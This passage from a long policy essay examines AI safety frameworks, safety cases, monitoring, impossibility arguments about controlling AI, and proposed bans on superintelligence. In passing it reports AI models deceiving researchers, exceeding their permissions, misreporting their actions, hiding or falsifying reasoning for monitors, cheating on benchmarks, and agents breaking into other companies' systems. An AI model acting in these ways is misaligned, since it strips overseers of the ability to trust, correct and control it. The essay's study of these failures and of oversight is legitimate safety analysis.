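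A proof may be worth the effort for the few components that every connection must pass through. Everywhere else, the 2026 incidents support routine checks and giving someone the authority to stop a test more strongly than they support proofs. By June 27, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders had traced the suspicious activity to the right evaluation, but they needed a rule requiring them to stop it.

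## What AI developers and regulators accept as evidence of safety

Rules about when to stop a test or withhold a model belong in a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. AI companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then built on them, as the research centre GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. None of the main frameworks or laws requires proof that a model is safe. Most require the developer to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, and some require it only to publish a plan and follow it.

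### The standards

Three of the documents come from companies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as the company described it in September 2025. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

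| Document | What it asks for | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | A "strong argument" against catastrophic harm, as a recommendation to the whole industry | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Risks reduced to "manageable levels" | A governance body inside the company |
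| EU code | Risks "determined to be acceptable" | The developer, then the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the developer follows | The attorney general, who can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California, from January 2027 | State officials |

No document in the table sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Anthropic comes closest to stating the limit that the theorems imply, though its reasons don't depend on Rice's theorem. It expects its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons to meet its own recommendation, but writes that it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting. For models that might sabotage its work, it gives the further reason that they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

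Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough from a danger threshold or if the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't build adequate safeguards in time, it committed to pausing. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in some situations, for instance if the company clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the model is safe.

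In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. Anthropic's argument about competition may be right, but it allows the company to release a model that is dangerous in absolute terms on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve any decision in which that comparison plays a major role.

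The EU code comes closest to a probabilistic rule. A developer that signs it must estimate how likely and how severe each large-scale risk is, set criteria for acceptable risk with a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model meets them. But the developer writes the criteria and can express its estimates in words rather than numbers. Signing is voluntary, although a developer can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model, which makes it the only outside body in the table with clear authority to overrule a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

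California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. The law doesn't specify how small the risk must be, so a developer could largely comply by writing a weak framework and following it. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, which would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to replace much of it with terms close to California's.

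### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. Suppose a company claims that its payment agent will cost customers no more than $10,000 a month. The agent makes a million payments a month, each capped at $50. Tests support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, so there should be at most 1,000 wrong payments, worth up to $50,000. The company's bank says it can reverse 80% of them, which leaves a loss of up to $10,000. A reviewer could accept the arithmetic but reject the case because, for example, the bank's figure comes from ordinary fraud rather than agent errors. If the bank could reverse only half of the wrong payments, the loss could reach $25,000.

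Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies the same structure to the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports the claim about misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

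These four kinds of evidence could share a weakness. If a model could hide its aims from the assessment, earlier models might have done so too, and Anthropic's good experience with them would then be misleading. Anthropic lists a related limitation, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may help Anthropic find gaps in the argument, but it is poor evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy.

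Anthropic states its conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% is accepting a risk 100 times as large as a reader who takes it to mean 0.01%.

Outside reviewers can criticise an Anthropic safety case, but the company's policy gives them no veto, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer are free to disagree with them. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR said that a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. It also said that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

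Reviewers also depend on what the company shows them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review, though it made no redactions. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten working days of access for a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the published summary, which METR then approved. Such a reviewer can spot a bad argument but may never learn that the company left out an important result.

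### OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous capability

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI based its assessment on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

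OpenAI acts when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the model is harmless. Failed attacks alone can't prove that claim, because the testers may have given the model the wrong tools or instructions. OpenAI's rule therefore resembles a sound verifier whose users treat "unknown" as a rejection.

How cautious such a rule is depends on what happens after a rejection. OpenAI's framework requires a developer of a Critical model to reduce the risks sufficiently even during development, but it does not ban the model.

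Anthropic had run into the same difficulty in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage, without waiting for the model to cross the threshold. By November, capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

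OpenAI also raised its requirements for training. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next. The company now wanted "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training. It didn't specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a later decision to resume is justified.

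### GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor

In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to launch in October. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala) reports that, according to the company's safety head, Saachi Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times for the cancellation.

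Comparing a new model's failure rate with its predecessor's is much easier than showing that the new model's rate is extremely low. Suppose the old model misreports its actions in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%. In 10,000 runs of each, testers should see about 100 failures from the old model and 200 from the new one, a gap too large to be chance. They can reject the new model without agreeing on how much misreporting would be acceptable.

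A new model can meet this standard and still be unsafe if the model it is compared with is also unsafe. Small declines can also add up. If the tests can't detect a 5% rise in the failure rate, 20 successive versions that each raise it by 5% will all pass, even though the rate ends up about 2.7 times as high. A developer can catch this by also comparing each new model with a fixed older one, but would still need tests that new models don't recognise.

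### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because every other danger could then arrive sooner. One way to cross it is to build models that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, if automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In the policy's example, an ordinary year multiplies a measure of computing and efficiency by 9, so two years of progress in one would multiply it by 81.

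The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.97 would mean multiplying by 76, compared with 81 for a twofold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

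On November 5, METR published a fuller study, for which its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

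In the policy's example, a rate of 1.1 would multiply the measure by about 11 in a year, and a rate of 2.9 by about 585. With so much uncertainty, no measurement could have shown whether Anthropic was just above or just below 2, so somebody had to make a judgement that few people could check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

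That week, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

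Acting on an expectation makes sense here because, if research is accelerating, a company that waits for precise measurements will get them after its models have improved further. Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop, though. Models that cross it count as "highly capable", and a heavily redacted risk report about such models must go to at least one outside reviewer. The November statement rests on future models, so it is unclear whether this requirement already applies to any current model.

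### Employees who want a stricter standard

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports accounts of these debates from more than two dozen people, who said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Training that rewards high scores can teach a model to get around safeguards, and some of the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the monitors. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully".

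Anonymous accounts are hard to check, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But employees can see evidence that is redacted for everyone else, so their doubts deserve some weight. Some of these employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Companies could also keep their strongest models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this, since most of it came from agents running a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A standard that applied only at release would not have applied to that model. OpenAI's framework covers development when a model reaches the Critical level, and California requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of using models internally. OpenAI also told Mills that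 it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### What would change if developers took the theorems seriously

Neither company cited an impossibility result as a reason for any of these decisions. OpenAI relied on test results and expert opinion in its two cases, and Anthropic relied on estimates of the speed of progress. A theorem about halting could not have replaced that evidence. The theorems support some changes to how developers collect and report evidence, and the rules already require some of those changes.

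No developer should claim that a general-purpose model is guaranteed to be safe. Anthropic already avoids such claims. California forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company would have trouble defending a guarantee of safety as reasonable. It could still guarantee something narrower, such as the signed-approval rule for payments.

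Developers should also evaluate a model again after each change, because a change can make a safe model unsafe. The rules require this only for large changes. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The reports California requires cover substantially modified models, and signatories of the EU code must update their reports when something materially undermines their case for accepting the risk.

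In all these cases, the developer has to decide whether a change is significant, which it may not know without testing. GPT-6.1 Astra was numbered as a minor version, but it was worse at staying within its permissions. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but barely affected version 5.1. A full review of every version would take too long, so a developer could run a short set of tests on each one and order a full review if any result changed by more than a set amount.

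Limits on self-modification are less developed. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems. It also recommends that when AI does much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, people consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence. But its policy doesn't require human approval for any particular kind of change. A sensible minimum would be to require a person's approval before a model can alter the tests, monitors or permissions that will apply to its successor. That rule will become harder to maintain if OpenAI is right that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

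Stated error rates would probably improve the evidence most. The EU code calls for estimates of probability but allows them to be given in words instead of numbers, and Anthropic's risk report mostly uses words. OpenAI said in its August statement on training that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, and that it aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes. OpenAI did not disclose what share of harmful actions the monitors missed.

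OpenAI could estimate the share of harmful actions its monitors miss by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones. If the monitors caught all of 3,000 planted actions, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, though only for the kinds of action planted. An outside reviewer could repeat the test on the next model and would have a specific reason to object to its release if the monitors missed more.

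## Prohibition, restriction or resilience as conclusions from the proofs

An outside reviewer who objects to a single release is asking for much less than some people who cite the impossibility proofs. They want governments to ban the most advanced AI altogether. Others accept the same proofs but want developers to build only certain kinds of AI, or want society to prepare for failures. All of them start from the claim that no procedure can guarantee the safety of every advanced AI system. Each policy also needs a further premise, which no theorem supplies:

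| Policy | Premise that the proofs don't supply |
|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence, perhaps forever | Any risk that remains without a guarantee is too high, and a ban would lower it |
| Build only narrow AI, or AI that can't modify itself | People can control these systems well enough, and will settle for them |
| Make society more resilient | Failures will be small or slow enough to notice and repair |
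| Run many different AI agents that check one another | The agents will rarely fail together or collude |

### Yampolskiy and the burden of proof

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who co-wrote the 2021 survey of impossibility results, argues that people can't permanently control an AI more intelligent than they are. His paper *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, as summarised by von Wendt and Ellen on the forum LessWrong, begins with two extremes. Under explicit control, an AI does exactly what someone orders. If the order is "Disobey!", the AI violates it whatever it does, so nobody can have complete explicit control. Under delegated control, the AI decides what is best for people, who have no control. Arrangements between these extremes trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either".

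People can't obey the order "Disobey!" either, and few owners would mind a machine that followed every order except self-contradictory ones. One commenter objected that the argument covers two extremes and doesn't support the claim that nothing between them could work. Linda Linsefors, another critic, thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest points and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

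The summary draws too much from Rice's theorem, which doesn't rule out checking one particular design. It concludes from the theorem that nobody can test for safety automatically, and it calls safety "the most non-trivial property possible", although non-triviality has no degrees in the theorem. The summary also cites the Good Regulator Theorem from control theory, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, and adds that people can't model a superintelligence. But someone who can cut off a machine's power only needs a model of its power supply. That model fails if the machine can arrange a second supply, so the danger depends on what the machine has access to.

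Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that people can control such an AI, and ideally he wants a constructive proof, which would show how to do it. Putting the burden on developers is reasonable because they impose the risk on everyone else and hold most of the evidence. But the summary states flatly that no safe design exists, and nobody has proved that control is impossible when a small risk is acceptable.

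The effect of putting the burden of proof on developers depends on the standard of proof. Regulators require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe enough, but they accept clinical trials as evidence. If they demanded proof that it would never harm a patient, they would approve nothing. Similarly, requiring developers to prove that a general-purpose AI will never do harm would in practice be a permanent ban, while requiring good evidence that the risk is below a stated level would be a licensing system.

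Yampolskiy's recommendations are milder than his conclusion suggests. According to von Wendt and Ellen, he would consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI. He also wants more safety research because he thinks people "can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". If so, the degree of safety matters, and the argument about guarantees doesn't address it.

### The claim that control must eventually fail

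Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry go further than Yampolskiy. They argue that an AI that learns and can maintain and replace all its own parts without human help would eventually cause human extinction, whatever its designers intended.

The argument has two steps. First, control works as a loop, in which a system detects what is happening, predicts the effects, compares them with the intended result and corrects any difference. Each stage misses something, so the system can't control all the effects of its own parts. Second, parts whose effects happen to help them last or multiply will become more common over time. Machines need different conditions from people. Making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400°C. The machinery would therefore gradually change the planet until people could no longer live on it, which Landry estimates would take less than 500 years.

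Errors in a control loop don't always accumulate, because later passes can catch what earlier ones missed. If a loop has five stages and each works 99% of the time, one pass succeeds about 95% of the time. But if each pass independently missed 5% of problems, only one in 8,000 would get past three passes. Ellen and Landry's case is stronger for effects that no sensor detects, because the loop would miss those every time.

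In a forum discussion, one critic replied that a sufficiently capable and well-aligned AI would foresee this process and prevent it, or shut itself down if it couldn't. The critic added that the AI could copy itself so accurately that almost no changes would ever accumulate. Simple error correction is powerful. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, keeping three copies and taking the majority cuts the chance of an error in that bit to about 3 in a trillion.

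Ellen answered that no AI can model all the effects of its own parts, and that error correction at one level doesn't prevent errors at a higher one. He is right that a perfectly copied program can still have harmful effects. But selection needs variants to choose from, and accurate copying removes many of them. The remaining variants would come mainly from learning and new hardware. The argument therefore depends on whether harmful variants spread faster than the AI or its overseers can remove them. Ellen asks whether more control is possible than is necessary, but he gives no figures for either.

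He concludes that people should never come close to building such machinery. Even if the argument is right, it applies only to machinery that can run its own mines, factories and power plants. It supports a ban on handing all of these over to AI, which would still allow a great deal of AI that depends on people.

### Narrow systems and fixed systems

Other people would ban only the designs that are hardest to check. For instance, the proofs about self-rewriting programs don't apply to a model that its developer has frozen, and a system that performs one task is easier to specify than a general-purpose one.

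But a narrow system can still be dangerous or hard to verify. Checking even simple properties of small neural networks is NP-hard in the worst case, and a model that could only break into computers would be narrow but dangerous. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins interact. The work seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. Restricting an AI to one field limits the kinds of harm it can do, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can foresee those harms.

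Self-modification is also hard to define. A model that never changes its own parameters could still design its successor. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind a proposed British ban, deals with this by making some automated AI research a crime. The offence covers research in which AI systems shape the goals or methods, unless a person has specified or approved these before each important stage. Developers could therefore continue with human approval, but reviewers may have too little time to judge what they approve. If an AI proposed 1,000 changes a day and each counted as a stage, one person working eight hours would have about 29 seconds for each change.

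Some AI executives now share the concern about self-improvement. In November 2026, after an Anthropic employee announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over an AI 1,000 times more capable than people in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He denied that this outcome is inevitable and urged the industry to change course. His warning is a judgement about what people could manage, and he cited no theorem.

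Wang said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people instead of self-improvement. Even under such a limit, the amount of computing power used for self-improvement could still grow. If a company uses 10% of its computing power for self-improvement and its total supply grows tenfold, that 10% equals its entire previous supply.

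A restriction also has to leave AI useful enough that developers will accept it. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that restricted machines could help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. If they are right, companies and governments will be under strong pressure to build unrestricted ones.

### Preparing for failures

Großmann draws almost the opposite conclusion from many of the same proofs. He argues that if nobody can guarantee alignment, waiting for a solution could delay measures that people need now. He also thinks a solution wouldn't be enough, because AI systems that each do what their users want can still cause harm together.

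One of Großmann's examples is a public body that relies on the effort of writing to limit how many comments it receives. Suppose a consultation usually attracts 500 comments and officials can read 50 a day, so they finish in 10 days. If AI agents submit 500,000 comments, reading them would take 10,000 working days, or about 40 years, even though each agent may have done what its user asked. The public body could recover by limiting how many comments each person may submit, and Großmann wants developers to help institutions make such changes quickly. He also recommends monitoring AI's effects on society after its release, reconsidering which uses to restrict, and holding the people who deploy agents responsible for what the agents do.

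These measures are sensible, but they aren't alternatives to a ban, since a government could both prohibit superintelligence and limit comments. Großmann's argument is strongest against people who treat alignment research as a substitute for other safeguards.

Großmann's own argument also implies limits to resilience. He points out that even a very low failure rate can produce many failures when millions of people use a system, and that an AI able to copy itself could spread a single failure widely. Society can absorb a flood of comments, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic. He replies to this kind of objection that nobody can reliably identify catastrophic risks in advance. That supports general preparations, such as backups and ways to shut systems down, but it also supports caution about building systems whose worst failures nobody can foresee.

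Haider similarly proposes moving resources from perfect containment to detecting failures and reducing the damage. Whether that helps depends on how fast the damage spreads. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents before finding any sign of tampering with its public models, but the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5 reached 15 real systems within about an hour, so a team that needed two hours to respond would have been too late to protect any of them.

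In a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose having many different agents check one another, since nobody can guarantee that any one of them is aligned. This could help if the agents have different weaknesses. In experiments with AI-written programs, different models shared fewer errors than copies of one model, though they still shared many.

Groups of agents can also behave worse than their members. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. In another study he cites, agents with a shared goal sometimes began to pursue conflicting goals when they could communicate privately. He notes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned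 to begin with.

Much depends on what an agent can do when it disagrees. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part, but they had no power to stop the others. Giving every agent a veto would let a single dissenter stop an action, but agents would also veto some harmless actions. If 20 agents each wrongly objected to 2% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they would block about a third of those actions.

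### What the proposed bans rest on

Most proposals for a ban rely on present ignorance or on evidence of risk, not on a proof of impossibility. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This condition makes sense only if control might be possible. It doesn't require a proof that control will work, since scientists often reach a consensus on strong but incomplete evidence. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists have to agree or what level of safety would be enough.

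Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed the statement. A year later, he said OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was "about time" and suggested that alignment might be impossible, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The possibility that alignment is impossible is a good reason to require evidence before building more powerful systems, but a weaker reason for a ban that no evidence could lift.

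The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, wants to stop all AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann quotes this passage to criticise the idea that anyone could solve alignment once and for all. If "solved" means developers can guarantee the behaviour of any AI, the theorems imply that the ban would never end. If it means they have very strong evidence about the particular systems they want to build, the ban could end, but someone would have to specify how strong the evidence must be.

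Two people could therefore support the same ban today and disagree about whether it should ever be lifted. Someone who believes that controlling superintelligence is impossible should oppose any procedure for lifting the ban, while someone who believes that researchers don't yet know how to do it should want such a procedure, along with funding for research that might meet its conditions.

#### The American bill

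In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they cited both recent incidents in which AI systems had broken into other companies' computers and AI executives' admission that they don't fully understand the technology. Both reasons concern present knowledge and risk. But Sanders also called for a ban on systems that people can't "fully control". If "fully" means with certainty, this could cover almost any general-purpose AI, including systems already in use.

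The bill combines a temporary pause on developing advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Developers would have to stop until a new federal department had established safety rules and a way to review models. They would then submit plans before developing a model and obtain approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause would therefore end when the government was ready to regulate, whether or not researchers had learned more about control.

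Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that merely matches people is much less capable than what most researchers call superintelligence, and developers might already have models that meet the second definition. A department proposed in the bill would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the choice between "match" and "exceed" could determine whether a company has to destroy its best model.

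Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying their own functions or helping someone design a biological weapon. AI models have already deceived people in tests. A developer could show that a model rarely deceives anyone, but showing that the model lacks the ability would be much harder.

Sanders had introduced a different kind of moratorium in the U.S. Senate in March. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. Congress could end that moratorium without any new evidence about whether people can control AI.

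#### The British bill

In the same month as the American proposal, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he told Parliament nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". This is a claim about what people know now, although in the same speech he called superintelligence a force "so uncontrollable" that it would endanger the country. Elsewhere, Sobel argued that the danger of losing control will grow the longer governments delay international talks, which suggests that they can still reduce it.

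ControlAI's draft depends more on what a system could do than on whether anyone can control it. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A developer with excellent evidence of control could still break the law by building such a system. Someone who deliberately works towards superintelligence can't use voluntary safety measures as a defence, although a court must consider them in sentencing. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

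The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to amend or repeal the law. This fits poorly with Sobel's argument about what people know now, because new knowledge wouldn't automatically trigger a review. By contrast, a minister's emergency order to stop a dangerous activity would expire within six months unless the minister reviewed it and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it. In a similar review of the ban, the minister could consider whether anyone had learned how to control superintelligence.

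The government would also have to set precautions that stop developers from greatly improving certain dangerous skills, including hacking and manipulation. It would first have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions provide "a reasonable degree of assurance", and then review this evidence at least every six months. ControlAI thus accepts imperfect assurance for the rules meant to prevent superintelligence, but would not permit building superintelligence at any level of assurance. This difference is consistent if the harm would be far worse than any benefit could justify. But it doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee, because the precautions aren't guaranteed to work either.

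### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that it would be unenforceable or would give the technology to a rival. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A guest commentary published by the defence think tank RUSI argues instead that no state would benefit if anyone built a technology that nobody could control.

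They disagree mainly about whether the winner would control the resulting AI. If it would, each country has a strong reason to get there first and to suspect the others of cheating. If it wouldn't, winning would be a disaster for the winner too. The proofs don't settle this because they don't establish how likely control is to succeed. A government that thinks its own engineers would probably succeed has little reason to accept RUSI's argument, even if it believes that guaranteed control is impossible.

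National laws are not enough on their own. ControlAI's draft doesn't cover work done entirely outside the United Kingdom, and both bills would require their governments to pursue international agreements. Inspectors could count chips more easily than measure intelligence, so the draft requires large providers of computing power to record who uses it, how much they use and, where known, for what. But such monitoring would become less effective as AI methods improved. If the computing needed to reach a dangerous ability halved every year, someone could reach it with about 3% of the original amount after five years.

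Some people who take the danger seriously still consider the proposed bans premature or too broad. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 70 British politicians, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support Sobel's bill. The government declined but was considering narrower measures against national security threats, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

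Supporters of a ban can reply that there may be no good time to act between too early and too late. Developers usually discover what a model can do after they have trained it, so a law covering only finished superintelligence would not apply until the danger already existed. This is why both bills also restrict earlier steps. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that one of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

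Opponents of a ban on superintelligence can also point out that people use many technologies without a guarantee of safety. Nobody has proved that common ciphers are secure or that an aircraft's software will fail less than once in a billion hours. This is a good answer to anyone who would ban AI only because no proof of its safety exists, but not to people who point to the 2026 break-ins or to models that deceive their testers. Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly without a guarantee, then grounded it after the second crash because the evidence had changed. Opponents of a ban need to specify what evidence would change their minds and how they would get it before an irreversible accident.

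## How to decide when control is only probable

People need a rule for weighing a benefit against a small chance of disaster before they can decide what evidence would justify releasing an AI system. Several such rules exist, and they can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts.

Suppose a company has built an AI system that would be worth $1 trillion to the world if it works as intended. There is a 5% chance that the system has a flaw that would cause an irreversible catastrophe and leave the world $9 trillion worse off than if the company had never released it. Catastrophe would therefore be $10 trillion worse than success. Another year of safety work would cut the risk to 3%, but each year of delay costs the world $50 billion.

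In this example, the impossibility proofs affect only the risk, p. They rule out a general method for showing that p is zero, but they don't show whether it is 5% or one in a billion. How much this matters depends on whether the company's rule treats zero risk differently from a very small risk.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If B is the benefit of success, L is the drop from success to catastrophe, and p is the probability of catastrophe, releasing is worth B − pL more on average than never releasing. This is positive when p is below B/L. Here the break-even risk is $1 trillion divided by $10 trillion, or 10%. At a risk of 5%, releasing now is worth $500 billion on average.

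Waiting can still be better. A year's wait reduces the expected loss by 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, and costs only $50 billion. Waiting is worthwhile whenever it reduces p × L by more than the delay costs. Suppose a second year would cut the risk from 3% to 2%, and a third would cut it to 1.6%. The second year would save $100 billion, which is more than it costs, but the third would save only $40 billion. The company should therefore release after two years, when the expected value is $700 billion.

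The proofs make little difference to this calculation. Even if the company could eventually reduce p to zero, under the rule it would stop earlier, once further reductions cost more than they saved.

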